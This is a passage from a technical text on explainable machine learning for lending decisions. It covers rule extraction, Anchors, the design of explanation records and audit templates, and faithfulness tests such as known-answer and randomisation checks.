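*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree. TREPAN first runs the network on the training cases and replaces their real outcomes with the network's decisions. Its first tree has no questions and gives everyone the most common decision. For the lender, this tree approves everyone and matches the network's decisions in 80% of cases.

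TREPAN then looks for the end point, or leaf, where a further question could improve agreement the most. It ranks leaves by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at leaf n, and fidelity is the agreement rate among them. The lender's starting leaf scores 1 × 0.20 = 0.20.

Before choosing the question for a leaf, the software collects a minimum number of cases that reach it (1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments). If the training data contain too few, it generates more and uses the network to label them. Ordinary tree-building programs can't do this, so they often choose the questions lower in the tree based on only a handful of cases.

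The software compares yes-or-no questions by their gain ratio, which measures how well a question separates the decisions, adjusted for how finely it divides the cases. In the lender's population, income has a gain ratio of 0.67 and debt 0.40. TREPAN starts with the income question because its ratio is higher, then tries to extend it into a question of the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" Asking whether an applicant has both low income and high debt (2 of 2) separates the decisions perfectly, which raises the ratio to 1 and leaves the tree needing no other question.

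A leaf becomes final once the software estimates with high confidence that nearly all cases there get the same decision. The user can also limit the number of questions, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15. On four datasets (heart disease, congressional votes and two DNA problems), the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases, using about 9 to 12 questions on average. These networks had at most 40 hidden units, and the paper doesn't report how often giving the same answer for every case would have agreed with them.

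Measuring agreement on made-up cases can mislead. TREPAN draws each feature separately, within the limits set by earlier questions, so it loses the link between income and debt. At the top of the lender's tree, 8.75% of made-up applicants would have both low income and high debt, compared with 20% of real ones. On the made-up applicants, the low-income rule agrees with the model 83.75% of the time and never refusing agrees 91.25% of the time, although the low-income rule agrees more often on real applicants. Craven and Shavlik avoided this problem by measuring agreement on real test cases.

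#### When a size limit removes a reason

A tree fitted to another model's outputs is a global surrogate, and its size limits can decide which reasons appear in it. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) generally required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases. Suppose the lender's provider sets the same limit for an ordinary tree, and the best first split is on income. If splitting the low-income applicants by debt would create a leaf with only 5% of the training cases, the software stops there, and debt doesn't appear in the rule for that group.

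The extracted rule is "refuse if low income". It omits debt because of a software setting, even though the model uses debt as much as income. A tree that split on debt first would have leaves of 15% and 20%, satisfy the same limit and match every decision, but a program that always chooses the best next split never tries it.

### Rules from large tree ensembles

Every path through a decision tree is a rule. A random forest combines the outputs of hundreds of trees, so it contains far too many paths to read. Some methods select a few of them. For example, inTrees scores each path by its error, coverage and length, and arranges the best into a list in which the first matching rule determines the prediction. Other methods pick or build one representative tree, or fit a new model to the forest's outputs.

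Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 of these methods on 11 simulations and 67 real datasets, and none was best on every criterion. For predicting categories, inTrees matched the forest's outputs most closely on average, although it sets its rules' predictions from real outcomes rather than from the forest. For predicting numbers, SLIM, which puts a small linear formula at each leaf of a tree, was the closest match on 23 of 28 datasets. The most compact trees in the simulations used two to five questions, but they were generally not the closest match to the forest's outputs.

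Some methods did not run reliably, and one produced results on only 13 of the 28 numerical datasets. The main archive for the R programming language removed the inTrees and SIRUS packages in January 2026 because of unresolved problems, so the researchers had to use archived copies. An auditor who wants to repeat an extraction may therefore need the provider's copy of the software as well as its settings.

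Newer work gives analysts finer control over the rules. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, let the analyst jointly limit the number of rules and the depth of each rule, and found that this improved accuracy. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) presents a method for explaining single cases. The method drops the trees that disagree with the ensemble about the case, then balances the accuracy of the remaining trees against the length of their rules.

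*RCProb* (2026) attaches a probability to each rule. An earlier method had given most of its rules near-certain probabilities, which could mislead a reader who took them at face value. The paper also found that several rules often matched the same case, although only the first match was used. A later rule in such a list is longer than it looks, because it also requires that no earlier rule matches.

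### Anchors: a rule for one case

An anchor is a rule for a single decision, with a stated precision and coverage. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it as a set of conditions A that the case x meets and that almost guarantees the same decision for other cases z:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ) ≥ τ.

Here f is the model's decision and τ is a threshold, set at 0.95. Among the rules that meet this threshold, the method selects the one with the highest coverage.

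The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, the software makes altered cases that meet the rule's conditions, runs the model on them and estimates the rule's precision. It uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It also keeps several of the best candidates at each step so that one bad choice does not spoil the result.

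For the applicant whom the lender refused at 0.90, a rule with no conditions has a precision of 20%, the share of applicants whom the model refuses. Among real applicants, "low income" has a precision of 80%, "high debt" 57%, and the two together 100%. The anchor at τ = 0.95 is therefore "low income and high debt", with a coverage of 20%. If the provider had set τ at 0.75, "low income" alone would have met the threshold and been chosen for its higher coverage, and the explanation would have left out debt.

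A rule's precision also depends on how the software makes the altered cases. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the columns named in the rule and draw the rest of the row from a validation set. Altered applicants with low income then have high debt only 35% of the time, the same rate as in the whole population, so the precision of "low income" falls from 80% to 35%. The same choice arises between conditional and interventional Shapley values. The 80% figure describes the lender's actual low-income applicants, but the 35% figure is better evidence of whether low income is enough by itself.

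In tests on three tabular datasets with three models each, the anchors' average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. Average coverage ranged from 28.6% for one lending model to 1.1% for a neural network that predicted reoffending, so a precise rule may apply to hardly anyone except the person whose prediction it explains. Anchors can also become very long near the decision threshold. Nine conditions were needed to explain one prediction about a man's salary, to which the model gave a probability of 0.57. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method requires dividing continuous features into bands, which can create arbitrary limits, and that it may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is too strict.

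Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's decisions on new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one anchor got 100% of the predictions they made right, compared with 68.3% for those who had seen one LIME explanation. After two explanations, the figures were 87.4% for anchors and 89.9% for LIME, though anchors still took less time to use. All the students had taken or were taking a machine learning course, so the result is a weak guide to how customers would do.

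An anchor can also omit reasons that would have been sufficient on their own. For an applicant whose income is not low and whose debt is modest, either condition alone guarantees approval. The method reports only the income condition because it covers 75% of applicants, while the debt condition covers 65%. The applicant would not learn that her modest debt was enough by itself.

### Equal agreement with different reasons

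Suppose again that every new customer has low income and nobody else does. "Refuse if new customer" agrees with the model in 95% of cases, the same as "refuse if low income". "Refuse if new customer with high debt" agrees in 100%. Testing on real applicants cannot show that this last rule misdescribes the model, which does not use customer status.

A made-up applicant can show that the rule is false. If the auditor submits an existing customer with low income and high debt, the model refuses and the rule approves. TREPAN would produce such applicants because it draws each value separately, which distorts its agreement rate but helps it find inputs where the rule and the model disagree. The Anchors procedure for tables would also help, since drawing income separately reduces the false rule's precision to 25%.

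The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Race mattered in the fitted model, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race and match the scores well even if COMPAS does not use it. Her argument shows that ProPublica could not infer COMPAS's inputs from the fitted model, but determining whether the score treats groups equally requires a comparison of outcomes.

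Mairhöfer and colleagues found the same gap in controlled conditions when they compared the variables in each surrogate with those in the forest. In a simulation where the outcome depended on an interaction, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but the variables it used were a poor match for the forest's. A single representative tree picked from the forest often preserved the choice of variables but predicted poorly. Agreement on outputs therefore cannot establish that an attribute played no part, or that the reasons in a refusal letter are the true ones. Establishing either requires tests that change the input in question.

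### Whether good rules should replace the model

Rudin's objection that a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary applies directly to extracted rules. She thinks imperfect rules are no better, because if they match the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a reader who cannot tell which one has no reason to trust any of them. For predicting recidivism, she points to three short rules based on age, sex and past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors.

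Her objection to imperfect rules is too strong when the rules only need to match the model's decisions. A provider can run the model and the rules on every applicant and withhold the explanation whenever they differ. In the loan example, that would catch every applicant with low income and modest debt. But it would not catch explanations that match the model's decision and give the wrong reason for it, so her conclusion still holds for letters that must give true reasons.

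Even if a rule matches the model on every decision, a lender may still need the model. "Refuse if both" does not reproduce the model's scores, so a lender that also uses them to set interest rates would lose information by switching to the rule, while one that only approves or refuses would not.

The most common objection is that readable models are less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared complex models with a readable one that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Over 13 datasets, the complex models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time on average, and the readable model did so 90.0% of the time. They conclude that using the readable model means a real loss of accuracy. However, a model that only adds up separate effects cannot represent a joint effect such as the lender's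 extra 0.40, which a rule with two conditions can easily represent. The gap is therefore a result for only one kind of readable model. Rudin's side can also choose a readable model that doesn't copy the black box, because, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes, many different models may predict about equally well.

Extraction can reduce the accuracy lost by switching to a readable model. On Craven and Shavlik's heart data, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, the tree TREPAN extracted from it in 81.8%, and an ordinary tree learned directly from the outcomes in 71.0%. A provider that rejects readable models because its first one performed badly may not have tried hard enough.

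Rudin concedes that building a good readable model takes expertise and computing time, but argues that a flawed model costs more than this when the stakes are high. Her argument is persuasive for a bank that makes thousands of loan decisions, but less so for a small organisation with no analysts.

Models supplied by vendors are the hardest to replace with readable rules. A vendor that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish three rules that anyone could copy, and the buyer cannot simplify a model it does not own. Rudin sees policy as the only remedy. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally good readable model exists or, more mildly, making organisations report how accurate readable alternatives are. Under draft guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, the buyer has primary responsibility for ensuring that the system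 can produce explanations. A buyer who can query the model can at least extract a decision tree and test it against real outcomes to learn how much accuracy the vendor's more complex model adds.

Replacing the model is therefore best justified when the extracted rules match nearly all its decisions, perform as well on real outcomes, and cover everything the organisation uses the model for. A high agreement rate alone is not enough. The rule "refuse if low income" agrees with the lender's model on 95% of decisions, but switching to it would raise refusals by a quarter, and the present model approves all the additional applicants who would be refused.

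### What to record about extracted rules

The record should state whether the cases used to calculate the agreement rate were real or made up, whether the software had already used them to build the rules, and which model version and threshold produced the decisions. The rule "refuse if both problems are present" agrees with the model in every case at the lender's threshold of 0.50. If the lender lowers the threshold to 0.30, the model also refuses everyone with only one problem, and agreement drops to 80%. The provider should also report the agreement rate of a rule that gives every applicant the same decision, for comparison.

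Measuring agreement by subgroup shows where the errors fall. The low-income rule agrees with the model for 95% of applicants overall, but the figure is 100% for those without low income, 80% for those with it, and zero for those with both low income and modest debt. ICO's *Task 3*, a checklist for organisations, includes making clear to staff who use explanation tools that these don't give a full picture of an opaque model. With a table of agreement by subgroup, those staff could see which explanations to doubt.

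The provider should also list every limit it set on the size of the rules, such as the minimum number of cases in a leaf or the maximum number of questions, and any conditions it removed afterwards. It should show how the rules change under a looser limit. In the lender's case, reducing the minimum leaf size from 10% to 5% of applicants brings debt back into the tree.

Finally, the record needs to include the number of cases that no rule covers and the decision they get by default. Suppose the provider writes the lender's policy as "approve if income is not low; approve if debt is modest; otherwise refuse". This list agrees with the model in every case, but every refusal comes from the default, so the rules contain no reason for refusing anyone.

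## Writing the explanation record

An explanation record is a file that lets an auditor reproduce an explanation, find each assumption behind it, read the test results and learn where the method fails. The settings an auditor needs differ between attribution, sensitivity analysis and rule extraction, but they all belong in this file. A provider can test its record by asking an analyst who did not work on the explanation to reproduce the numbers from it.

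*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) separates auditability from explainability. A system is auditable if outsiders can examine it systematically against set standards, which requires documentation, traceable data and access to logs. A system can meet these requirements even if no one can explain its outputs. A clear explanation can also be impossible to audit, for example when a loan officer understands a chart but the lender has deleted the reference data used to produce it.

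### Templates for explanation methods

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed a standard form with 36 fields in five groups. The functional fields cover the models and data that a method suits, the computation it needs, and its assumptions, such as independent features. The operational fields cover the intended audience and use, and the data and parts of the model that an explanation draws on. Eleven usability fields describe the explanation from the reader's point of view, including its brevity and its soundness, which is their word for faithfulness. The safety fields cover what an explanation reveals about the model and its training data, how people could misuse it, and how much it varies. The validation fields record user studies and experiments on synthetic data.

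In their completed sheet for LIME, Sokol and Flach report that the standard software sorts the values in a table into bands before making altered copies, then draws a random value from within each band to run the model. They recommend stating whether a sheet describes the theory or an implementation, which helps because an auditor who knew only the LIME formula would miss this extra source of randomness. They also advise fixing the random seed and warn that LIME has no specified minimum number of copies for a stable explanation.

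A Fact Sheet describes an explanation method, so every lender that uses LIME could use the same one. It has no place for the lender's model version, the seed it used or the person who chose the number of copies. Anyone familiar with the method can write a Fact Sheet, but an explanation record consists mostly of details that only the provider knows. A provider can still attach the sheet to its record instead of describing the method again.

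The explainability card that Lago and colleagues designed is closer to what an auditor needs, because it documents an explanation method as applied to a named model and task. Its descriptive part gives the method's name, type and software, the intended audience, the assumptions and failure cases, and the design of any validation study. Its quantitative part reports consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Measuring usefulness requires a study in which medical professionals use the explanations. Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three measures on synthetic mammograms.

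The card has no pass thresholds, and Lago and colleagues expect each application to define and justify its own. A provider that borrows the card should write the threshold beside each result, with the date it was set, because a threshold chosen after the test is weak evidence. As the paper describes it, the card also lacks fields for reference data, random seeds, rejected alternatives and later changes.

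ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), is a technical specification that serves as a guide to explanation methods rather than a form to fill in. The March 2025 draft covers a system from inception to retirement and has an annex on limitations, including overly persuasive explanations, but none of its headings concerns record-keeping.

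The ISO/IEC definitions are useful, however, because they distinguish two kinds of explanation. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification gives enough information to choose that decision, whether or not that information affected the system. "She has missed payments to another lender" might justify refusing the loan applicant, but it cannot be the model's rationale because the model has no such input. An explanation record should identify which of the two it contains, since only a rationale can support the claim that a letter gives the true reasons.

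### Templates for models and systems

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what developers of high-risk systems must put in their technical file. For credit scoring, this requirement applies from December 2027. The file must cover the system's version and general logic, the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions, and dated, signed test reports. It must also describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A Shapley chart could be one of these measures, but Annex IV does not require developers to state its reference data or value function. Two developers could therefore file the same description even if their charts rank the reasons for an applicant's score differently.

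Public auditors have concentrated on how organisations develop and run their models. Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, which summarises the white paper by the five European audit offices, argues that ample documentation lets auditors without specialised skills do much of the work. It also calls for well-commented code and extensive records of hardware and software, so that an auditor with enough technical knowledge can test whether the development is reproducible. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, a catalogue from the same group of offices and Brazil's, includes change control and monitoring in live use.

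Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, drew on the white paper and an earlier Dutch framework for its own audits. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* includes a question on whether the organisation recorded the reasons for its design choices, and another on whether the algorithm is explainable and the organisation tried to balance explainability against performance. An organisation could satisfy the second question with charts that nobody had tested.

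The Norwegian auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and turn the ratings for each principle into a percentage. Transparency has eight questions, so an agency that kept no record of its reasons could score 88% if it rated high on the other seven. That may be acceptable for comparing agencies, but it would be a bad way to grade an explanation record, because one missing field can make the explanation impossible to reproduce.

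*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) covers version control most thoroughly. The European Data Protection Board commissioned the checklist, which does not necessarily reflect the board's official position. It lists a version history, the training parameters for every version, a digital signature over the code and its accompanying files, and the algorithms that developers tested and rejected. It covers explanations in much less detail. The sample model card has a line for "explainability profiling" but has no instructions for filling it in.

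*Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues, 2025), published by internal auditors at the bank UniCredit, mentions explanation methods. The auditors check that the documentation covers parameters, assumptions and limitations, that someone has justified the choices based on expert judgement, and that the results are reproducible. They also use SHAP and LIME to check whether results are interpretable and make business sense. Business sense is a test of plausibility, so a bank that follows the programme still needs evidence of faithfulness. The programme recommends that auditors work in the same computing environment as the developers, because different software versions can prevent them from replicating the model's results. An outside assessor can rarely do this and depends on the versions listed in the record.

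### The fields of an explanation record

The table compares five of these templates with the twelve fields that an explanation record needs. "Method" means that the template covers the field for an explanation method, at least in general terms. "Model" means that it covers the field for the model or the system around it.

| Field | Fact Sheets | Explainability card | AI Act Annex IV | Norwegian audit questions | Data protection checklist |
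|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and claim | method | method | model | model | model |
| Model version and access used | access only | model, but no version | model | change control only | model |
| Method, software and version | method | method | method | no | no |
| Reference data | method | no | no | no | no |
| Handling of correlated inputs | method | method | no | no | no |
| Sample size and random seed | method | no | no | no | no |
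| Output explained | method | method | no | no | no |
| Grouping of inputs | method | no | no | no | no |
| Test results | method | method | model | model | model |
| Known failures | method | method | model | model | model |
| Who chose what, and alternatives tried | no | no | model | model | model |
| Date and change history | method | no | model | model | model |

A provider could complete all five templates without recording which rows served as reference data for a particular refusal. Only the model templates include reasons for choices, although the choice of explanation method needs them just as much.

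Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, warn that an organisation can pick an explanation method after the fact to make bias look small. A lender could do the same with reference data by trying several groups and keeping the one that makes low income seem less important. The record should therefore list every setting the provider tried, with the results of each, and the provider should settle on its method before it explains real decisions.

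A lender that refuses thousands of people a year can keep most of the twelve fields in a standing record, because they stay the same until someone changes the model, the method or the reference data. Each refusal then needs only a short case entry with the applicant's inputs, score and attributions, a copy of the letter, and the version number of the standing record. If a customer complains, an auditor can combine the case entry with that version of the standing record.

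When a field is empty, the auditor can't tell whether the item is irrelevant or someone forgot it. Galdon Clavell's list of supporting documents has a column for justifying each missing document, and an explanation record can do the same for empty fields. For example, the entry for the seed could read "No seed, because the calculation uses no random sampling."

### A completed record and a poor one

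Suppose the lender uses Shapley values to explain the score of 0.90 for the applicant with low income, high debt and no history with the lender. The reference data are 1,000 applications, half with low income and half with high debt. New customers make up 80% of the low-income applicants and 20% of the others, and debt is unrelated to either income or customer status. The record identifies each file by its digest, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes when the file changes.

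| Field | Completed record | Poor record | Defect in the poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and claim | Evidence for the refusal letter. Low income and high debt raised the score from 0.40, the reference average, to 0.90. Being a new customer had no effect. | "Explains the decision" | Makes no claim that an auditor could test |
| Model version and access used | Refusal model 3.1, digest attached; threshold 0.50; full access to the model | "Credit model" | Fits every version the lender has ever used |
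| Method, software and version | Exact interventional Shapley values; in-house script 1.2, with a list of libraries and their versions | "SHAP" | Covers several value functions and programs |
| Reference data | All 1,000 applications from 2025; digest attached | "A sample of customers" | Does not say whom the applicant is compared with |
| Handling of correlated inputs | Income and customer status are correlated. The script varies them separately, so it overrepresents some rare combinations. | "SHAP deals with this" | Hides the choice between interventional and conditional values |
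| Sample size and random seed | All 8 feature sets with all 1,000 rows; no random sampling, so no seed | "Default settings" | Defaults can change when someone updates the software |
| Output explained | Refusal score, not log odds or the decision. Low income 0.25, high debt 0.25, new customer 0. | "Risk: debt 93%, income 7%" | Gives no unit, and percentages conceal the starting score |
| Grouping of inputs | None. Low income is below €2,000 a month; high debt is above €10,000. | Blank | Leaves unclear what "debt" includes |
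| Test results | The values add up to 0.50, as they should. Without low income or without high debt the score is 0.30; with customer status changed it is still 0.90. A second analyst got the same values. | "Loan officers found the reasons sensible" | Reports plausibility only |
| Known failures | The equal shares come from the Shapley rule. Another reference group can reverse the ranking. The values apply to this applicant only. | "None" | Does not say whether anyone looked |
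| Who chose what, and alternatives tried | The model team chose the settings on 3 March 2026 and a validator approved them. All-zero reference: 0.40, 0.40 and 0. Conditional values: 0.17, 0.26 and 0.07, rejected because they credit an input the model does not use. | "Data science team" | Conceals any search for a convenient result |
| Date and change history | Decision and explanation on 12 October 2026. Record version 2; version 1 had no threshold. | "2026" | Cannot be matched to the model in use that day |

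The completed record lets an auditor recalculate the rejected alternatives as well as the chosen values. The conditional version assigns 0.07 to customer status because 80% of new customers have low income, which raises their expected score from 0.40 to 0.52. A reader who disagrees with the lender's preference for interventional values can see how much that choice changes the values.

A numerical example also supports the warning that the values apply to only one applicant. With the same reference data, a second applicant with low income but modest debt gets a value of 0.15 for low income, compared with 0.25 for the first. Staff who reused the first applicant's values in a letter to the second would misstate the reasons for the decision.

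The percentages in the poor record come from the reference group in which 90% of people have low income and 10% have high debt. Reporting percentages makes the result look simpler, but an auditor can no longer use the sum rule to work out the starting score and rule out some possible comparison groups.

### How long to keep the record

The legal minimum retention periods are poorly coordinated. Regulation B generally requires a US lender to keep its records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant. De Palma and colleagues' audit programme includes the AI Act's rule that logs of high-risk systems must be kept for at least six months, a duty that the Digital Omnibus has also postponed. The Act also requires developers to keep the technical file for ten years. A developer that kept records only for the EU minimum periods could describe its method for ten years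 but would lose the log of a particular refusal after six months.

Case entries are most useful while the customer or an authority can still challenge the decision. A lender should set the retention period on that basis and record its reasons, because the GDPR does not allow it to keep personal data longer than it needs to. Galdon Clavell suggests checking for a policy on keeping a sample of training data for audits, at minimal or acceptable risk to the people whose data it contains.

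Reference data raise the same problem, since they usually describe real customers. The loan model has only eight kinds of applicant, so the lender can replace its 1,000 rows with eight counts and get exactly the same Shapley values. This doesn't work for a model with hundreds of features, so the provider has to keep the rows under restricted access. If one customer later has her data erased, the explanation changes slightly. For example, removing one person with neither low income nor high debt from the 1,000 rows lowers the attribution for low income from 0.2500 to 0.2498. The record should state how much a reproduced result may differ from the original.

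The provider also needs to keep the old model in working form, along with the software versions it depends on. An organisation that buys its model often cannot do this alone. The supplier may update the model without notice, and the buyer's queries then go to a different model from the one used to refuse the customer. Riksrevisjonen asks whether buyers have agreements with their suppliers on logging, backups and change management. For explanations, the agreement should also require the supplier to keep each retired version and run old cases through it on request.

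### Logs that reveal later changes

An ordinary log records the provider's own account of events, and someone with access can edit it before an audit. Kareem and Çeliktaş built a prototype that makes such edits visible. For each decision, the software writes a packet, which the organisation signs. The packet contains the inputs, the prediction, the attributions, a counterfactual, the time, the model's identifier and the digest of a diagram in which the organisation has declared in advance which causal influences on a decision it considers acceptable.

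The software then combines the digests of many packets into a single code and links each new code to the one before. If someone alters an old packet, its digest no longer matches, and neither do the codes that depend on it. In tests, mostly with 10,000 synthetic applicants, the prototype handled about 4,120 packets a second, so the computing load is unlikely to be an obstacle for most lenders. Between 99.3% and 99.4% of the packets passed verification, and all the failures came from faults that the researchers deliberately introduced.

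The protection starts only once the packet exists. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the organisation issuing the packets is honest; if a lender logs a false reason, the log will preserve it. A dishonest lender could also rebuild the whole chain and sign it again, unless someone outside holds a copy of the earlier codes. Sending the latest code to an auditor every month would provide that copy. Unlike a date typed into a document, the log could then prove that the lender had fixed its reference data before it refused the applicant.

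Digests can reveal personal data when there are few possible inputs. The loan model accepts eight combinations of inputs, so anyone who had the digest of an applicant's inputs could compute all eight digests and see which one matched. Adding a long random value to the inputs before computing the digest prevents this if the lender keeps the value secret.

### What each reader receives

Validators and supervisors who test the explanation need the full record, as do authorities and courts that weigh a claim of trade secrecy. Customers need a short account. Internal auditors often need only the standing record, the test results and a sample of case entries.

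Full detail can help people cheat. Sokol and Flach point out that when a model uses thresholds, counterfactuals tend to reveal their exact values. If the lender tells many applicants how much debt they would need to repay, the applicants can compare letters and work out that the limit is €10,000. Some could then move just enough debt into a partner's name. Sokol and Flach suggest vaguer wording, such as "slightly more", as a partial remedy. But an applicant who needs €200 more income a month learns little from "slightly more", so the lender should save such wording for cases with a real risk of manipulation.

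Attributions can also reveal who was in the training data. Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, trained an attacking model on the SHAP values of a fraud detector. It correctly classified 61.67% of transactions as in or out of the training set, compared with 50% expected by chance. They had deliberately overfitted the detector and given the attacking model correctly labelled examples, so this was close to a worst case. The result is a good reason not to publish attributions in bulk, but a weak reason to withhold a refused applicant's own attributions from her.

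Gul and Homayounvala propose adding random noise to the SHAP values before sharing them. Noisy values no longer obey the sum rule, so an auditor who received only those would see what looks like an error. A provider that uses noise should keep the original values and the noise settings in the full record.

Shorter versions may leave things out, but they must not contradict the full record. The lender should keep a copy of every version it sends, with a reason for each omission. An auditor can then compare the letter with the full record and ask, for example, why the letter mentions debt but not income when both have a value of 0.25.

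## Testing whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation can misdescribe a model even when an auditor can reproduce every number in the explanation record. Faithfulness tests are meant to detect this error. A sensible order is to try the explanation software on a model whose workings are known, then check that the software's output depends on what the real model has learned, and then change the real model's inputs to see whether its scores move as the explanation implies. An auditor needs several tests because each one misses errors that another can detect.

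### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the auditor runs the provider's explanation software, with the provider's settings, on a model simple enough to explain by hand, such as the loan formula. With all-zero reference data, software that computes Shapley values should return 0.40 for low income, 0.40 for high debt and 0 for being a new customer. If it returns 0.25 for each of the first two, it is probably using different reference data from those in the record. If it returns a nonzero value for being a new customer, the software or its settings are wrong.

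The auditor has to decide what the right answer is before running the test. LIME can return 0.60 for income and debt, which is also correct but answers a different question. In a linear model, the weights can serve as the right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that this generally fails for non-linear models, where a feature's contribution can vary from case to case. In the loan formula, high debt adds 0.20 to one applicant's score and 0.60 to another's, so the auditor can't check local explanations against a single list of important features.

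Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built a benchmark for tabular data with a separate answer for every case. Its three artificial datasets each have 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. Only five or six of the features determine the class, through weighted sums in the linear dataset, through squares, waves and products in the sparse one, and mostly through products of two features in the interaction one. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five explanation methods, including his own, AGOP-IxG. This method multiplies inputs by gradients after filtering out directions in which the network's output rarely varied during training.

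For each method, the table gives the average rank correlation between its attributions and the correct ones, followed by the share of credit it assigned to irrelevant features.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 6.6% | 0.52; 24.4% | 0.53; 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16.0% | 0.51; 40.9% | 0.47; 49.6% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17.2% | 0.36; 61.9% | 0.23; 62.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56; 24.5% | 0.40; 45.3% | 0.43; 52.6% |
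| Input × gradient | 0.52; 29.9% | 0.40; 46.1% | 0.43; 53.6% |

AGOP-IxG scored highest on both of these measures, but no method scored highest on every measure in every dataset. LIME was better at picking out the most important features in the linear data (0.915 against 0.895), and SHAP was ahead by 0.001 in the sparse data. LIME was nearly the best method when the relationships were linear and the worst when they weren't. A provider therefore can't justify using LIME on a model with joint effects by showing that it works on a linear one.

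The benchmark is also a flawed test of faithfulness, because Katakam took the right answers from the formulas that generated the data, not from the networks. According to the paper, the network fitted its training cases perfectly, including random errors in their class labels, although its accuracy on new cases was about 84% or 85% in the two non-linear datasets. A network may well use irrelevant features to memorise random errors, so some of the credit given to those features could be faithful even though the benchmark counts it as wrong. Katakam left out misclassified cases for a similar reason, but a network can also use irrelevant features when it gets the class right. For the non-linear datasets, Katakam also calculated the right answers by multiplying inputs by gradients, which may favour a method that does something similar.

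An auditor can avoid the first problem by explaining a formula directly, without training a network to imitate it. The formula should have as many inputs as the provider's model, with similar correlations between them and some joint effects. Success on three inputs is little evidence that the software will work on 300, because it can test every combination of features for a small model but has to sample them for a large one.

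### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on the model's parameters. The analyst explains a case, replaces some or all of the trained parameters with random numbers, and explains the case again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't be describing what the model learned. Suppose the analyst replaces the weights 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40 in the loan formula with 0.05, 0.50 and 0.10. The Shapley values for income and debt change from 0.40 and 0.40 to 0.10 and 0.55, so they pass the test. A standard chart that the lender attached to every refusal would fail, because it would be the same whatever the weights were.

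Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018). Heatmaps need such a check because they can look convincing while depending little on the network. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that explanations of image models often resemble the output of simple edge detectors. An outline of a tumour looks like a good explanation, but an edge detector would draw the same outline even if the network were untrained.

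Passing the test is weak evidence, however. If a programming error swapped the columns for income and debt, the loan values would change from 0.40 and 0.40 to 0.55 and 0.10 when the weights changed, so the faulty script would pass even though it gives each feature the other's share. Haufe and colleagues also criticise this test and deletion tests because they can't show whether an input carries information about the real outcome. They are right, but the test was designed to answer a more basic question. It is useful for rejecting a method, as long as the auditor can change the model's parameters.

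Lago and colleagues, who designed the explainability card, combined randomisation with deletion in an experiment on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion in a known position. The detector had been trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius, and they made the test harder by using lesions of 5 mm radius. They compared two kinds of heatmap. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures the effect on the prediction, while Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's internal feature maps.

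When the researchers randomised layers of the network, both the Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM heatmaps changed. In a separate test, they masked the part of each image where the heatmap was brightest. The model's accuracy fell consistently when they used the Ablation CAM heatmaps, but stayed largely intact when they used the Eigen CAM ones. They concluded that Ablation CAM was more faithful. Its heatmaps also matched the lesions' positions better.

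The masking result is more informative than the randomisation result. Randomising a network's layers damages its accuracy whatever the heatmap looks like, so the loss of accuracy doesn't help to compare two heatmaps. Masking is useful for comparing them because a faithful heatmap should be brightest over something the model needs. One of the paper's examples is therefore less persuasive than the overall result. It treats a heatmap as more faithful because the heatmap changed a lot after masking, but the prediction stayed the same, which suggests that the model did not need the highlighted area. The experiment covers one detector and one kind of image, so it supports a preference for Ablation CAM only in similar uses.

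### Deletion tests

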